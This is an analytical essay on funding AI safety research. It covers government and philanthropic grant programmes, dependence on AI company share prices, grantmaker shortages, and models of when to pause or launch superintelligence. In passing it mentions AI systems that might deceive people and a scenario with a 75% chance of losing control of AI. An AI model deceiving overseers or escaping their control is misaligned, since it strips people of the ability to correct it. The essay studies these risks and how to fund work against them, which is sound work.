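The Alignment Project, a British grant programme, provides the best examples of funding for methods that companies neglect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes Scientist AI, a system that Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are studying what an AI system should remember, because its designer can deliberately make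 it forget things, which an employer can't do to an employee. AI companies have little reason to pay for either project while their customers want agents that do more and remember more.

### Governments, donors and developers as payers

Governments have far more money than any donor, as Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out in a debate with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Americans now give about $600 billion a year, and even if AI wealth added $100 billion to that, public budgets would still be vastly larger. Reich thinks a successful charitable project usually needs a government to extend it to everyone.

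A government can also get information that companies withhold from outsiders. The UK government says its AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the Alignment Project, has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. AISI can combine that access with intelligence that no foundation could obtain, about foreign systems or attempts to steal models. However, Berger said government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. Some AISI researchers left to help found Resolution, the alignment nonprofit.

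Governments award grants more slowly than philanthropic funders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applications to the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million in 12 days for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

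Some of that difference comes from how the two funders select proposals. AISI compared more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and asked expert reviewers and a moderation board to judge the best, while Coefficient Giving considered one proposal at a time. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. That saves weeks but gives colleagues fewer chances to notice a mistake. An open competition is also more likely than a funder's contacts to find an unknown researcher.

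Donors can also accept more failure than governments can. Berger describes much of Coefficient Giving's work as "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of the grants produce the whole portfolio's value. If each of 100 independent projects has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is 63%, but most likely 99 or all 100 will fail. A foundation can defend that record to its donors more easily than a minister can defend it to parliament.

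But donors are unelected, and Reich regards large-scale philanthropy as a use of private wealth for public influence that deserves scrutiny like any other power, especially when taxpayers subsidise it. He thinks philanthropists should fund long experiments and then ask a legislature to adopt the ones that work. Berger thinks this demands too much public justification from people giving away their own money. He also points out that markets and elections both neglect some people. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, for example, can't vote in American elections, and their families can't pay enough to interest a drug company.

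Berger's argument also applies to superintelligence, because most of the people it could harm have no vote in the country that builds it. Reich's objection is weaker for research than for lobbying, since a legislature can ignore a research paper, but it is stronger when donors choose which definition of safety a whole field works on.

A third possibility is to make the developers pay through a levy. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% levy would have raised about $170 million from Anthropic that quarter, or about $680 million a year at the same rate. If every developer had to pay, a careful one would not fall behind by contributing, which removes the main problem in the race model. But a legislature would have to pass the levy, and Congress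 has not yet agreed on simpler rules about testing. Officials would also have to choose the projects, so a levy would raise more money without helping the government spend it faster.

A law could instead require developers to do safety research. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This approach suits faults that inspectors know how to test for, but it works badly for the problems that matter most for early funding, because nobody can check compliance when no test exists. If the law required developers to spend a set share of their money on safety research, they could comply by relabelling security and monitoring that they needed anyway.

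### The record since 2015

The first large donations were small by current standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to start a grant programme, which chose 37 research projects in 2015. Musk also helped fund OpenAI, which began that December as a nonprofit. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the Resolution grant at around four times what Musk gave OpenAI, which implies that he gave about $40 million.

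Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The table shows some of the main recent grants.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 60 research projects | £27 million available | £50,000 to £1 million each |
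| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | $108 million base, the rest conditional |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36 million | Awarded in November 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Over the next two years |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million | Renewal over three years |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute programme | Four research projects | $165,000 each | One year, with a possible second |

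The Canadian grants are part of the Alignment Project. CIFAR, the research institute that runs the Canadian programme, also provides computing resources and expert support. The project's whole first round was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

The Alignment Project is also only partly publicly funded. It began with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also belong to the coalition. The companies' money paid for work outside their own laboratories, but if a programme relies on AI companies for its next round of funding, the people running it may hesitate to support research that could embarrass those companies.

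In February 2026, *Funding 60 projects* promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, the programme's website described a similar round as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared to apply in the summer had to seek other funding. Donors can also withdraw opportunities to apply. Coefficient Giving, for example, closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating projects themselves.

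In 2023, the US National Science Foundation worked with Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, on a $20 million programme for safe machine learning. Such a partnership can let a donor use a government's review process and reach universities it doesn't know.

### Research that also speeds up AI

OpenAI is the clearest case of donations for AI safety also helping to speed up AI. Musk, who said he was worried about the dangers of AI, helped fund the nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017 for similar reasons. It became one of the leading developers of powerful AI.

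Safety research can produce capability spillovers, which are gains in what AI systems can do. The best-known example is learning from human preferences, which began as a safety method and made ChatGPT possible. The Alignment Project may be funding another. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing optimisers often produce strong models, but researchers can't predict which of many possible models will result. The optimiser that Silverstein developed with Bruno De Luca should follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers steer training towards safer results. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, developers will want to use it even if they have no interest in making models safer.

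Safety progress is also hard to measure separately from capability. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general capability. A funder who rewards progress on such a test may therefore be paying for stronger AI. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that some safety gains are more separate, because such brief training probably added little general ability. However, they did not report whether any of the methods raised it. The agents could also contribute to capability research, since software that can run experiments on honesty can probably run experiments on programming.

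Some funders avoid whole subjects because the research could also make models more dangerous. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker who mostly makes grants below $50,000 calls research on the inner workings of models mostly harmful to fund, because they expect it to reveal how to make models dangerously capable before it reveals how to align them. The same post describes testing as over-funded, because a test can warn people about a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix one. Coefficient Giving evidently disagrees about testing, since it is paying Epoch AI to expand its benchmarks. Those benchmarks show the public how fast AI is improving, but they can also give developers a target.

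The usual reply is that capability research is so much larger that safety grants barely affect it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends 100 units of money on capability research and 1 on safety research, and a safety project receives a grant of 0.01. Suppose also that half of the project's work advances capability as much as ordinary capability research would. The grant then increases safety research by 1% and capability research by 0.005%, so the proportional gain for safety is 200 times as large.

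This is convincing for an ordinary project, but a few projects may produce most of the spillovers, just as a few produce most of the breakthroughs. If 99 projects have no effect on capability and the hundredth makes AI systems useful to hundreds of millions of people, the average effect is a poor measure of the danger. The funder has to ask how much the most successful version of each project would help a developer.

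A funder can also change how researchers work. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing but rules out large training runs. Researchers can show a developer a dangerous result before publishing it, or publish a test without the training method that would raise the score. Each restriction reduces some of the openness that made outside money attractive.

### Money that depends on AI companies' share prices

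Much of the new money for safety research may come from the companies that the research is meant to make safer. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away 10% of their assets each year, the total would be around $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation gives.

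Reich noted that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, and that a private foundation has to pay out only 5% of its assets. Giving 5% of $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year, while giving 1.5% would provide $5.6 billion. Berger accepts that the possible outcomes vary much more widely than his figure suggests. Reich also acknowledged that the figure could be too low, because people who expect superintelligence within ten years have good reason to give their money away before then.

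Anthropic listed on 19 November, selling shares at $83. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including staff options, below the $2 trillion discussed in October. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares in a new Public Benefit Fund.

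When the shares opened at $111.50, the founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion. The $38 billion difference was almost as much as Berger's estimate of new giving for a whole year.

Little of this money can arrive quickly. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most holders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders may have to wait a year. KSL reported that at least one founder planned to donate within weeks. Neither the pledge nor the projection sets aside a specific share for AI safety, and poverty and animal welfare charities are hoping for the same money.

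OpenAI has not gone public. In September, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Sam Altman had said the company would not hurry. By December, OpenAI had delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Berger attributed roughly half of the projected money to the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in the company. The foundation can give before the listing, and had promised $1 billion for all its causes by the end of 2026.

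Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. How much a fall in valuations matters depends on its cause. If AI progress stalls, donors will have less money, but the work will also be less urgent. If a price war cuts profits while models keep improving, the money will disappear without reducing the danger. After a serious accident, shares could fall just when safety researchers need funding.

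Donors may also have a conflict of interest. If a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for a study that lowers their price by 5%, the foundation loses $50 million on top of the grant. Selling the shares would end the conflict, but many of the new donors can't sell until 2027.

Existing money reduces the dependence for now. Coefficient Giving's staff expected around $1 billion for AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose wealth began with Facebook. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million of its giving in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Multi-year grants also help because they let Redwood and Epoch plan beyond the next change in share prices. But Coefficient Giving now supports Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Asterisk, the magazine that published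 Berger's debate with Reich, so a change of mind there could affect the field as much as a market crash.

### More money than people to use it

Grantmakers describe a shortage of people both to choose projects and to do the research. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that staff time was the main limit on its work, and that promising projects outnumbered the people available to carry them out. It still expected to reject many good proposals in favour of more important ones.

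In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or between $17 million and $33 million each. The next table gives figures from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders and their budgets. Its staff counts include everyone who focuses on AI safety, which may be why the count for Coefficient Giving alone is higher than Hazell's worldwide estimate.

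| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Expected money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |

Two people can give away $250 million by writing a few very large cheques, but they can't look for unknown researchers or visit 200 laboratories. Finding the right projects takes the most time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving wrote that they had received no good applications to fill many critical gaps. They had begun to plan projects themselves and recruit people to lead them, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

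The shortage already existed when the organization was called Open Philanthropy. Favaloro, then a grantmaker there, wrote that it had too few staff for technical grants. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

The Alignment Project seems to have faced a similar limit. It shortlisted 101 applications and supported 60. If all £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000, and supporting the other 41 at the same rate would have cost about £18 million. That is a small sum for a government and less than Coefficient Giving committed in an average week in August. To spend much more than that, AISI would have had to accept proposals it had rejected at the first stage, find new applicants or make larger grants.

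Safety organizations can use some extra money without hiring many more people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and to offer higher salaries so that they can compete for staff. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but doesn't try to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Reich suggested that universities could absorb $100 million or even $1 billion relatively quickly. They have the buildings and administrators, but may not have enough supervisors who understand alignment.

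Higher salaries can also just move researchers between organizations. If a nonprofit doubles a researcher's pay to attract her from another nonprofit, the field spends more without gaining a researcher. Higher pay eases the shortage only if it brings in people from other subjects, who must then be trained, or keeps current researchers from leaving.

It is better to prepare before the new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It started Project Tailwind to find people who could lead ambitious new safety organisations. In its grant to Resolution, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need, so Coefficient Giving doesn't have to pay for a larger organisation than Resolution manages to build.

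### Displaced spending and false assurance

A grant adds less safety research than it appears to if a company would have paid for the same work. If outsiders give $10 million for research on a safety problem and the company cuts its own spending on that problem by $9 million, total spending on it rises by only $1 million. The company can then use the $9 million to make its models more capable.

Lack of money would be a poor reason for public or philanthropic funders to support research Anthropic already wants to do. The company was due to receive about $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the most difficult safety work was still ahead and that Anthropic would keep investing in safety research. Outsiders can't yet check that promise against a complete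 safety budget.

No one has directly measured how much companies cut their own safety spending when donors spend more. Companies' incentives suggest large cuts to work on faults that annoy customers, and very small cuts to research on systems they don't expect to sell for years. Outside money sometimes leads companies to spend more. Donors trained evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic later asked to inspect their systems, and Anthropic then paid Accenture for similar work.

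Grants can also draw people away from jobs at AI companies. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. Someone who leaves can publish freely and choose questions without a product manager's approval. But she may lose access to unreleased models, and the company may replace her with someone less concerned about safety, or not replace her at all. A funder who counts her as one new safety researcher leaves out the effect of her departure on the company.

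False assurance is a more serious problem because it can increase the danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and an outside test detects half of such faults. If the developer fixes every fault the test finds, the chance of a remaining fault falls to 10%. But if people trust the good result and use the model in three times as many hospitals and power stations, the expected harm from the fault is 1.5 times what it would have been without the test.

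A test with these figures does more harm than good if people respond by more than doubling their exposure. An independent evaluator's name may encourage this, even if the evaluator looked at only one narrow question. For example, a hurried reader could easily take OpenAI's list of evaluators as a general endorsement of the company.

Funders can reduce this risk by paying evaluators to state clearly what a test could have missed, and by paying for their right to publish those statements. They can also support people who try to defeat the test. Refusing to pay for evaluations would not solve the problem, because companies could still test themselves and announce that they had passed.

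### Questions to ask about a proposal

A funder can turn these objections into questions for the applicant.

1. Would a developer with no interest in safety want the result? If so, the applicant should estimate how much sooner it could bring both superintelligence and adequate safety methods, and say what the team would keep private. Silverstein and Ganguli's project would need separate answers for predictable training and faster training.
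2. Could the team finish something useful if AI shares fell by half and no other donor appeared? A five-year project that needs a new grant every year fails this test unless each year's results are valuable by themselves.
3. Who will do the work, and what would they do otherwise? If the applicant can't name most of the team, the funder can release the money in stages as people join.
4. Would an AI company pay for this work before anyone needed it? The funder can ask several companies directly, and give less if the research would mainly improve a product they already sell.
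5. What will people do differently if the result is reassuring? The applicant should name the precautions that someone might drop, and say who can publish the finding if it is bad.

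## How much to spend, and how early

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when deciding whether a safer road junction is worth building. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million for a measure that, on average, saves one of them. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, which is different from what they would pay to rescue someone they know.

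Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this ordinary cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of being killed is at least five ninths of that. After allowing for Americans who will die of other causes first, they put the average American's risk at about 1% over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that many measures available to governments pass this cost-benefit test, and that the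 United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Rough calculations show how demanding the test is for AI safety research. They assume a value of $10 million per statistical life, close to the figures American agencies use, and a population of 340 million.

The same steps convert Ord's 10% estimate for AI into a risk of about 0.55% per American per decade. Removing all of that risk would be worth about $54,500 to each American and $18.5 trillion to the country. A $10 billion programme over the decade would therefore pay for itself if it removed 1/1,850 of that risk. Coefficient Giving would spend about $10 billion in ten years at the rate it expects for 2026.

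These calculations leave out the benefit to everyone outside the United States and use an old forecast. Ord got his 10% by combining a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so keeping the 20% gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within about 12 years instead of a century. The programme would then need to remove only about one part in 18,000 of the risk.

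A sceptic can choose figures that weaken the case. If the risk is a tenth of Ord's original estimate, the programme has to remove one part in 185 of it. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed when they wrote and human-level AI did not. The value of a statistical life is also reliable only for small changes in risk. Few people could pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death, although the method implies that they should want to.

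Cost-benefit analysis shows how much risk $10 billion would have to remove to be worth spending, but not how much it would remove. Someone who thinks safety research achieves nothing can therefore accept every number above and still oppose the spending.

A government could be right to fund a project that a donor should reject, because the donor can save lives elsewhere for much less money. Suppose a donor could save a life for $5,000 by preventing disease in a poor country, and so could save 2 million people with $10 billion. To save as many people on average by preventing a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion, the same money would have to lower the probability of the catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. That is about 4% of Ord's original AI risk for a decade, and roughly 70 times the reduction the American government would need.

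### Future generations

Some philosophers argue for much larger budgets by counting people who have not been born. If extinction would prevent trillions of good lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability could outweigh almost anything else. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using this argument to guide a democratic government. Many voters don't think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk.

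Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to reduce existential risk even if future generations don't matter at all, because the deaths of billions of living people are reason enough. They also think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. The exceptions are projects that do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these as far as present voters are willing to pay for them.

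The larger claims usually depend on the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall to almost nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad has also challenged these claims. According to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), he emphasises that people have mostly asserted this idea without a strong defence.

The value of safety work in the very long run depends mainly on what happens after the danger it addresses, which nobody can observe. Suppose humanity has a 17% chance of destroying itself in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive another 4.9 centuries (0.83 / 0.17). Removing all the risk from the present century alone would raise that to 5.9, a gain of one century, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain ten years. But if the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, removing the present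 17% adds 1,700 centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect the danger to fall eventually. In their model, technology makes people richer and more able to destroy themselves, and a government decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. If this effect is strong enough, the yearly risk rises at first, but a sensible government eventually spends enough on safety to bring it down. Safety is then a luxury good, meaning that a society should spend a larger share of its income on it as it grows richer.

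Their model also appears to count against slowing technology down, because faster growth shortens the dangerous period. They acknowledge that this conclusion can fail if governments choose badly enough, or if only some technologies speed up. In one of their examples, technology becomes more dangerous over time while the tools that protect people improve on a fixed schedule. If the danger grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If technology accelerates but the protective tools do not, the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5 and eventual catastrophe is certain. This is close to the worry behind premise 4, that commercial incentives speed up capability research much more than safety research.

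Anyone who agrees with Thorstad has to reject the largest estimates of what AI safety research is worth, but this doesn't affect the calculation for people alive today.

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Gan mentions that Jones also asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Like a levy on developers, such a tax would raise money from the activity that creates the danger, so revenue would grow with capability research.

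### Waiting for a safer launch

The value of early research also depends on how long people are willing to wait before they launch a superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but it leaves people exposed to the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or disaster from other causes. A safe superintelligence might prevent some of those deaths and disasters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Damon Binder published in 2021.

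Let p be the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe. Research reduces p at a rate g, so after t years p = p₀e^(−gt), where p₀ is the risk at the start. Let m be the background hazard. The probability that people survive the wait and then launch safely is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at the rate gp. It also puts at stake the 1 − p chance of a safe launch, at the rate m. The best moment comes when the gain has fallen to the level of the loss:

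gp = m(1 − p), or p = m / (m + g)

Suppose the risk from launching, p, starts at 20% and falls at a rate g of 0.3 a year, while the background hazard, m, is 1% a year. In this model, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%, which takes 6.1 years. If earlier research had halved the starting risk to 10%, they would launch at the same 3.2% after only 3.8 years. The launch would be no safer, but people would face 2.3 fewer years of background hazard, raising the overall chance of success from 91.1% to 93.2%.

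If developers launch immediately, halving the starting risk raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, a gain of ten percentage points instead of the two gained when they wait. Early research is therefore worth about five times as much if competition forces developers to launch as soon as they can. People who expect such a race have more reason to fund research now than people who expect a long, orderly pause before superintelligence.

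The right value of m, the yearly hazard, depends on whose survival counts. Ord's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics come to about 0.08% a year, even if every such disaster permanently ends civilisation. Someone who cares about the survival of civilisation, using that figure, should wait 14 years, until the launch risk is about 0.3%. An individual with 40 years left to live faces a yearly hazard of about 2.5% and, on the same assumptions, would accept a launch after 3.2 years at a risk of 7.7%.

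### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom takes the individual's side of this comparison, considering only the interests of people who already exist and leaving future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence would cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be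 33%.

In practice, waiting is also an option. The table applies the formula from Bostrom's appendix to a launch that would initially carry a 50% risk of catastrophe.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. If research removes only 2% of the risk each year, people die faster than the launch becomes safer, so waiting doesn't help them. If it removes 90% a year, most of the risk is gone within two years. The longest waits come in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes most of a decade.

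Early safety research is valuable even to someone this impatient. In the 10% row, halving the starting risk to 25% cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to 2.8. At the present death rate, about 400 million people would die in those 6.6 years. A person who wants superintelligence soon, and expects it to cure ageing, has a strong reason to pay for safety research today.

Bostrom then changes several assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, they should wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, caring less about the distant future can favour an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than those who are young and comfortable. If a medical advance reduced ageing without superintelligence, everyone would lose less by waiting.

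For funders, the most important change is in the pace of safety research. Bostrom expects moderate progress before the system exists, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and theory. Once they have the system, he expects a "safety windfall" that lasts weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and finally a slowdown as they run out of tractable problems. On these assumptions, the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", his term for reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

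Not all the money can be saved for the final pause, because trained staff, equipment and tests have to be ready when it begins. In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, and they run a test each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. They do better by waiting to launch until the results are good than by choosing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this works only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

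He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into military programmes, or let unused computing power build up and cause a sudden jump afterwards. He also suggests that a failed campaign for a pause could still help, because governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

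Most of his results depend on counting only existing people. If his hazard of 2.5% a year is replaced with a civilisation-level hazard of 0.08%, even slow safety progress is worth waiting for, and the case for a quick launch largely disappears. His paper is better evidence about what self-interested people might accept than about what would be best for humanity over centuries.

### Spending in the last 18 months

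Two papers by Gan, both from November 2026, examine timing at the end of the process. They share one scenario, so their results don't confirm each other. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. It assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way if nobody slows down. Gan takes the scenario's main judgments from the AI Futures Project and does not claim to have estimated these figures.

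In both models a laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The usual shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of having a system of the current strength, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. When safety research gets its usual 5% share of computing power, a month of it removes 8.3% of that danger. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so doubling the share speeds up safety research by only about a fifth.

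In the first paper, Gan asks where additional computing power for safety should come from and when to use it. He supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, and allows no stage of development to be delayed by more than a year. If customers give up a constant share, safety research gets 14.8% of computing power throughout, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the laboratory instead uses the same budget to start with more than a third of its computing power on safety, then reduces that share as its systems improve, the chance falls to 51%.

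The early spending does better because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less, because the models they use are weaker then and the laboratory has less computing power to withhold.

Front-loaded spending also comes close to the best plan Gan found when the laboratory could slow capability research as well. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for three budgets. The last two columns differ in whether customers can use the computing power that capability research frees up when it finishes.

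| Services that customers lose | Customers pay for all extra safety | Research may also slow, customers can use released computing power | Research may also slow, customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest budget, being allowed to slow capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. Returns also diminish strongly in the first column. The first 11.5% of services gives a reduction of 24 points, while doubling the budget from 34.5% to 69.1% gives only six more. At that level it is much better to slow capability research too.

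Whether computing power for safety research should come from capability research or from customers depends on how a laboratory divides its computing power now. Gan finds that if capability research uses more than 64% of it, slowing that research a little hurts customers less than taking more computing power from them directly. Anthropic may be above that level, but its accounts don't show research separately.

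Gan also tested whether a regulator could choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Across ten versions of the technology, the chosen rule was within 0.28 points of the best one a fully informed regulator could have picked from the same list. In three further versions, where safety research also advanced capability, the loss was several percentage points. On these figures, knowing whether a project also advances capability is more useful than knowing exactly how productive it is.

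In this model, "early" means before month 15 of 18. The laboratory's systems make only half of their total gain in capability by then, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The result therefore doesn't show that donors should have paid for research in 2014, or even in 2026. The model can give some idea of what research before the 18 months might be worth. If it produced enough lasting knowledge to halve the hazard throughout, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50%. That is about as good as the 11.5% budget, and it would take nothing from customers during the 18 months. At the usual share, the laboratory would need eight months to learn as much.

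### Learning first or learning later

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both that the hazard in any month will stay within about 4.9% for three leading companies together, and that no stage of development will be more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both commitments.

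One workable plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat the original course of development. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan satisfies both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. It then leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years and receive nothing until month 30.

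Better evidence lowers the cost of the promises. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of learning is enough and the five-year cost falls to 4.1%. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. An early project that measured this could be worth more than one that tried to improve safety directly, because governments would then know how long a pause they need.

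Gan then compares different dates for a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety. Waiting could help because stronger models may make safety research more productive and because knowledge gained later has less time to become outdated. The table shows the results in the same scenario.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in risk if it begins at once | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month |
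|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a worthwhile gain only in the last row, where both advantages apply, and even there the gain is only about three percentage points. Higher productivity isn't enough by itself because a year of research at the assumed rate already removes almost 90% of all later danger, so better research can remove only part of the rest. If half the knowledge becomes outdated, the same year of research removes only about two thirds of the final system's danger, which leaves more for later research to remove.

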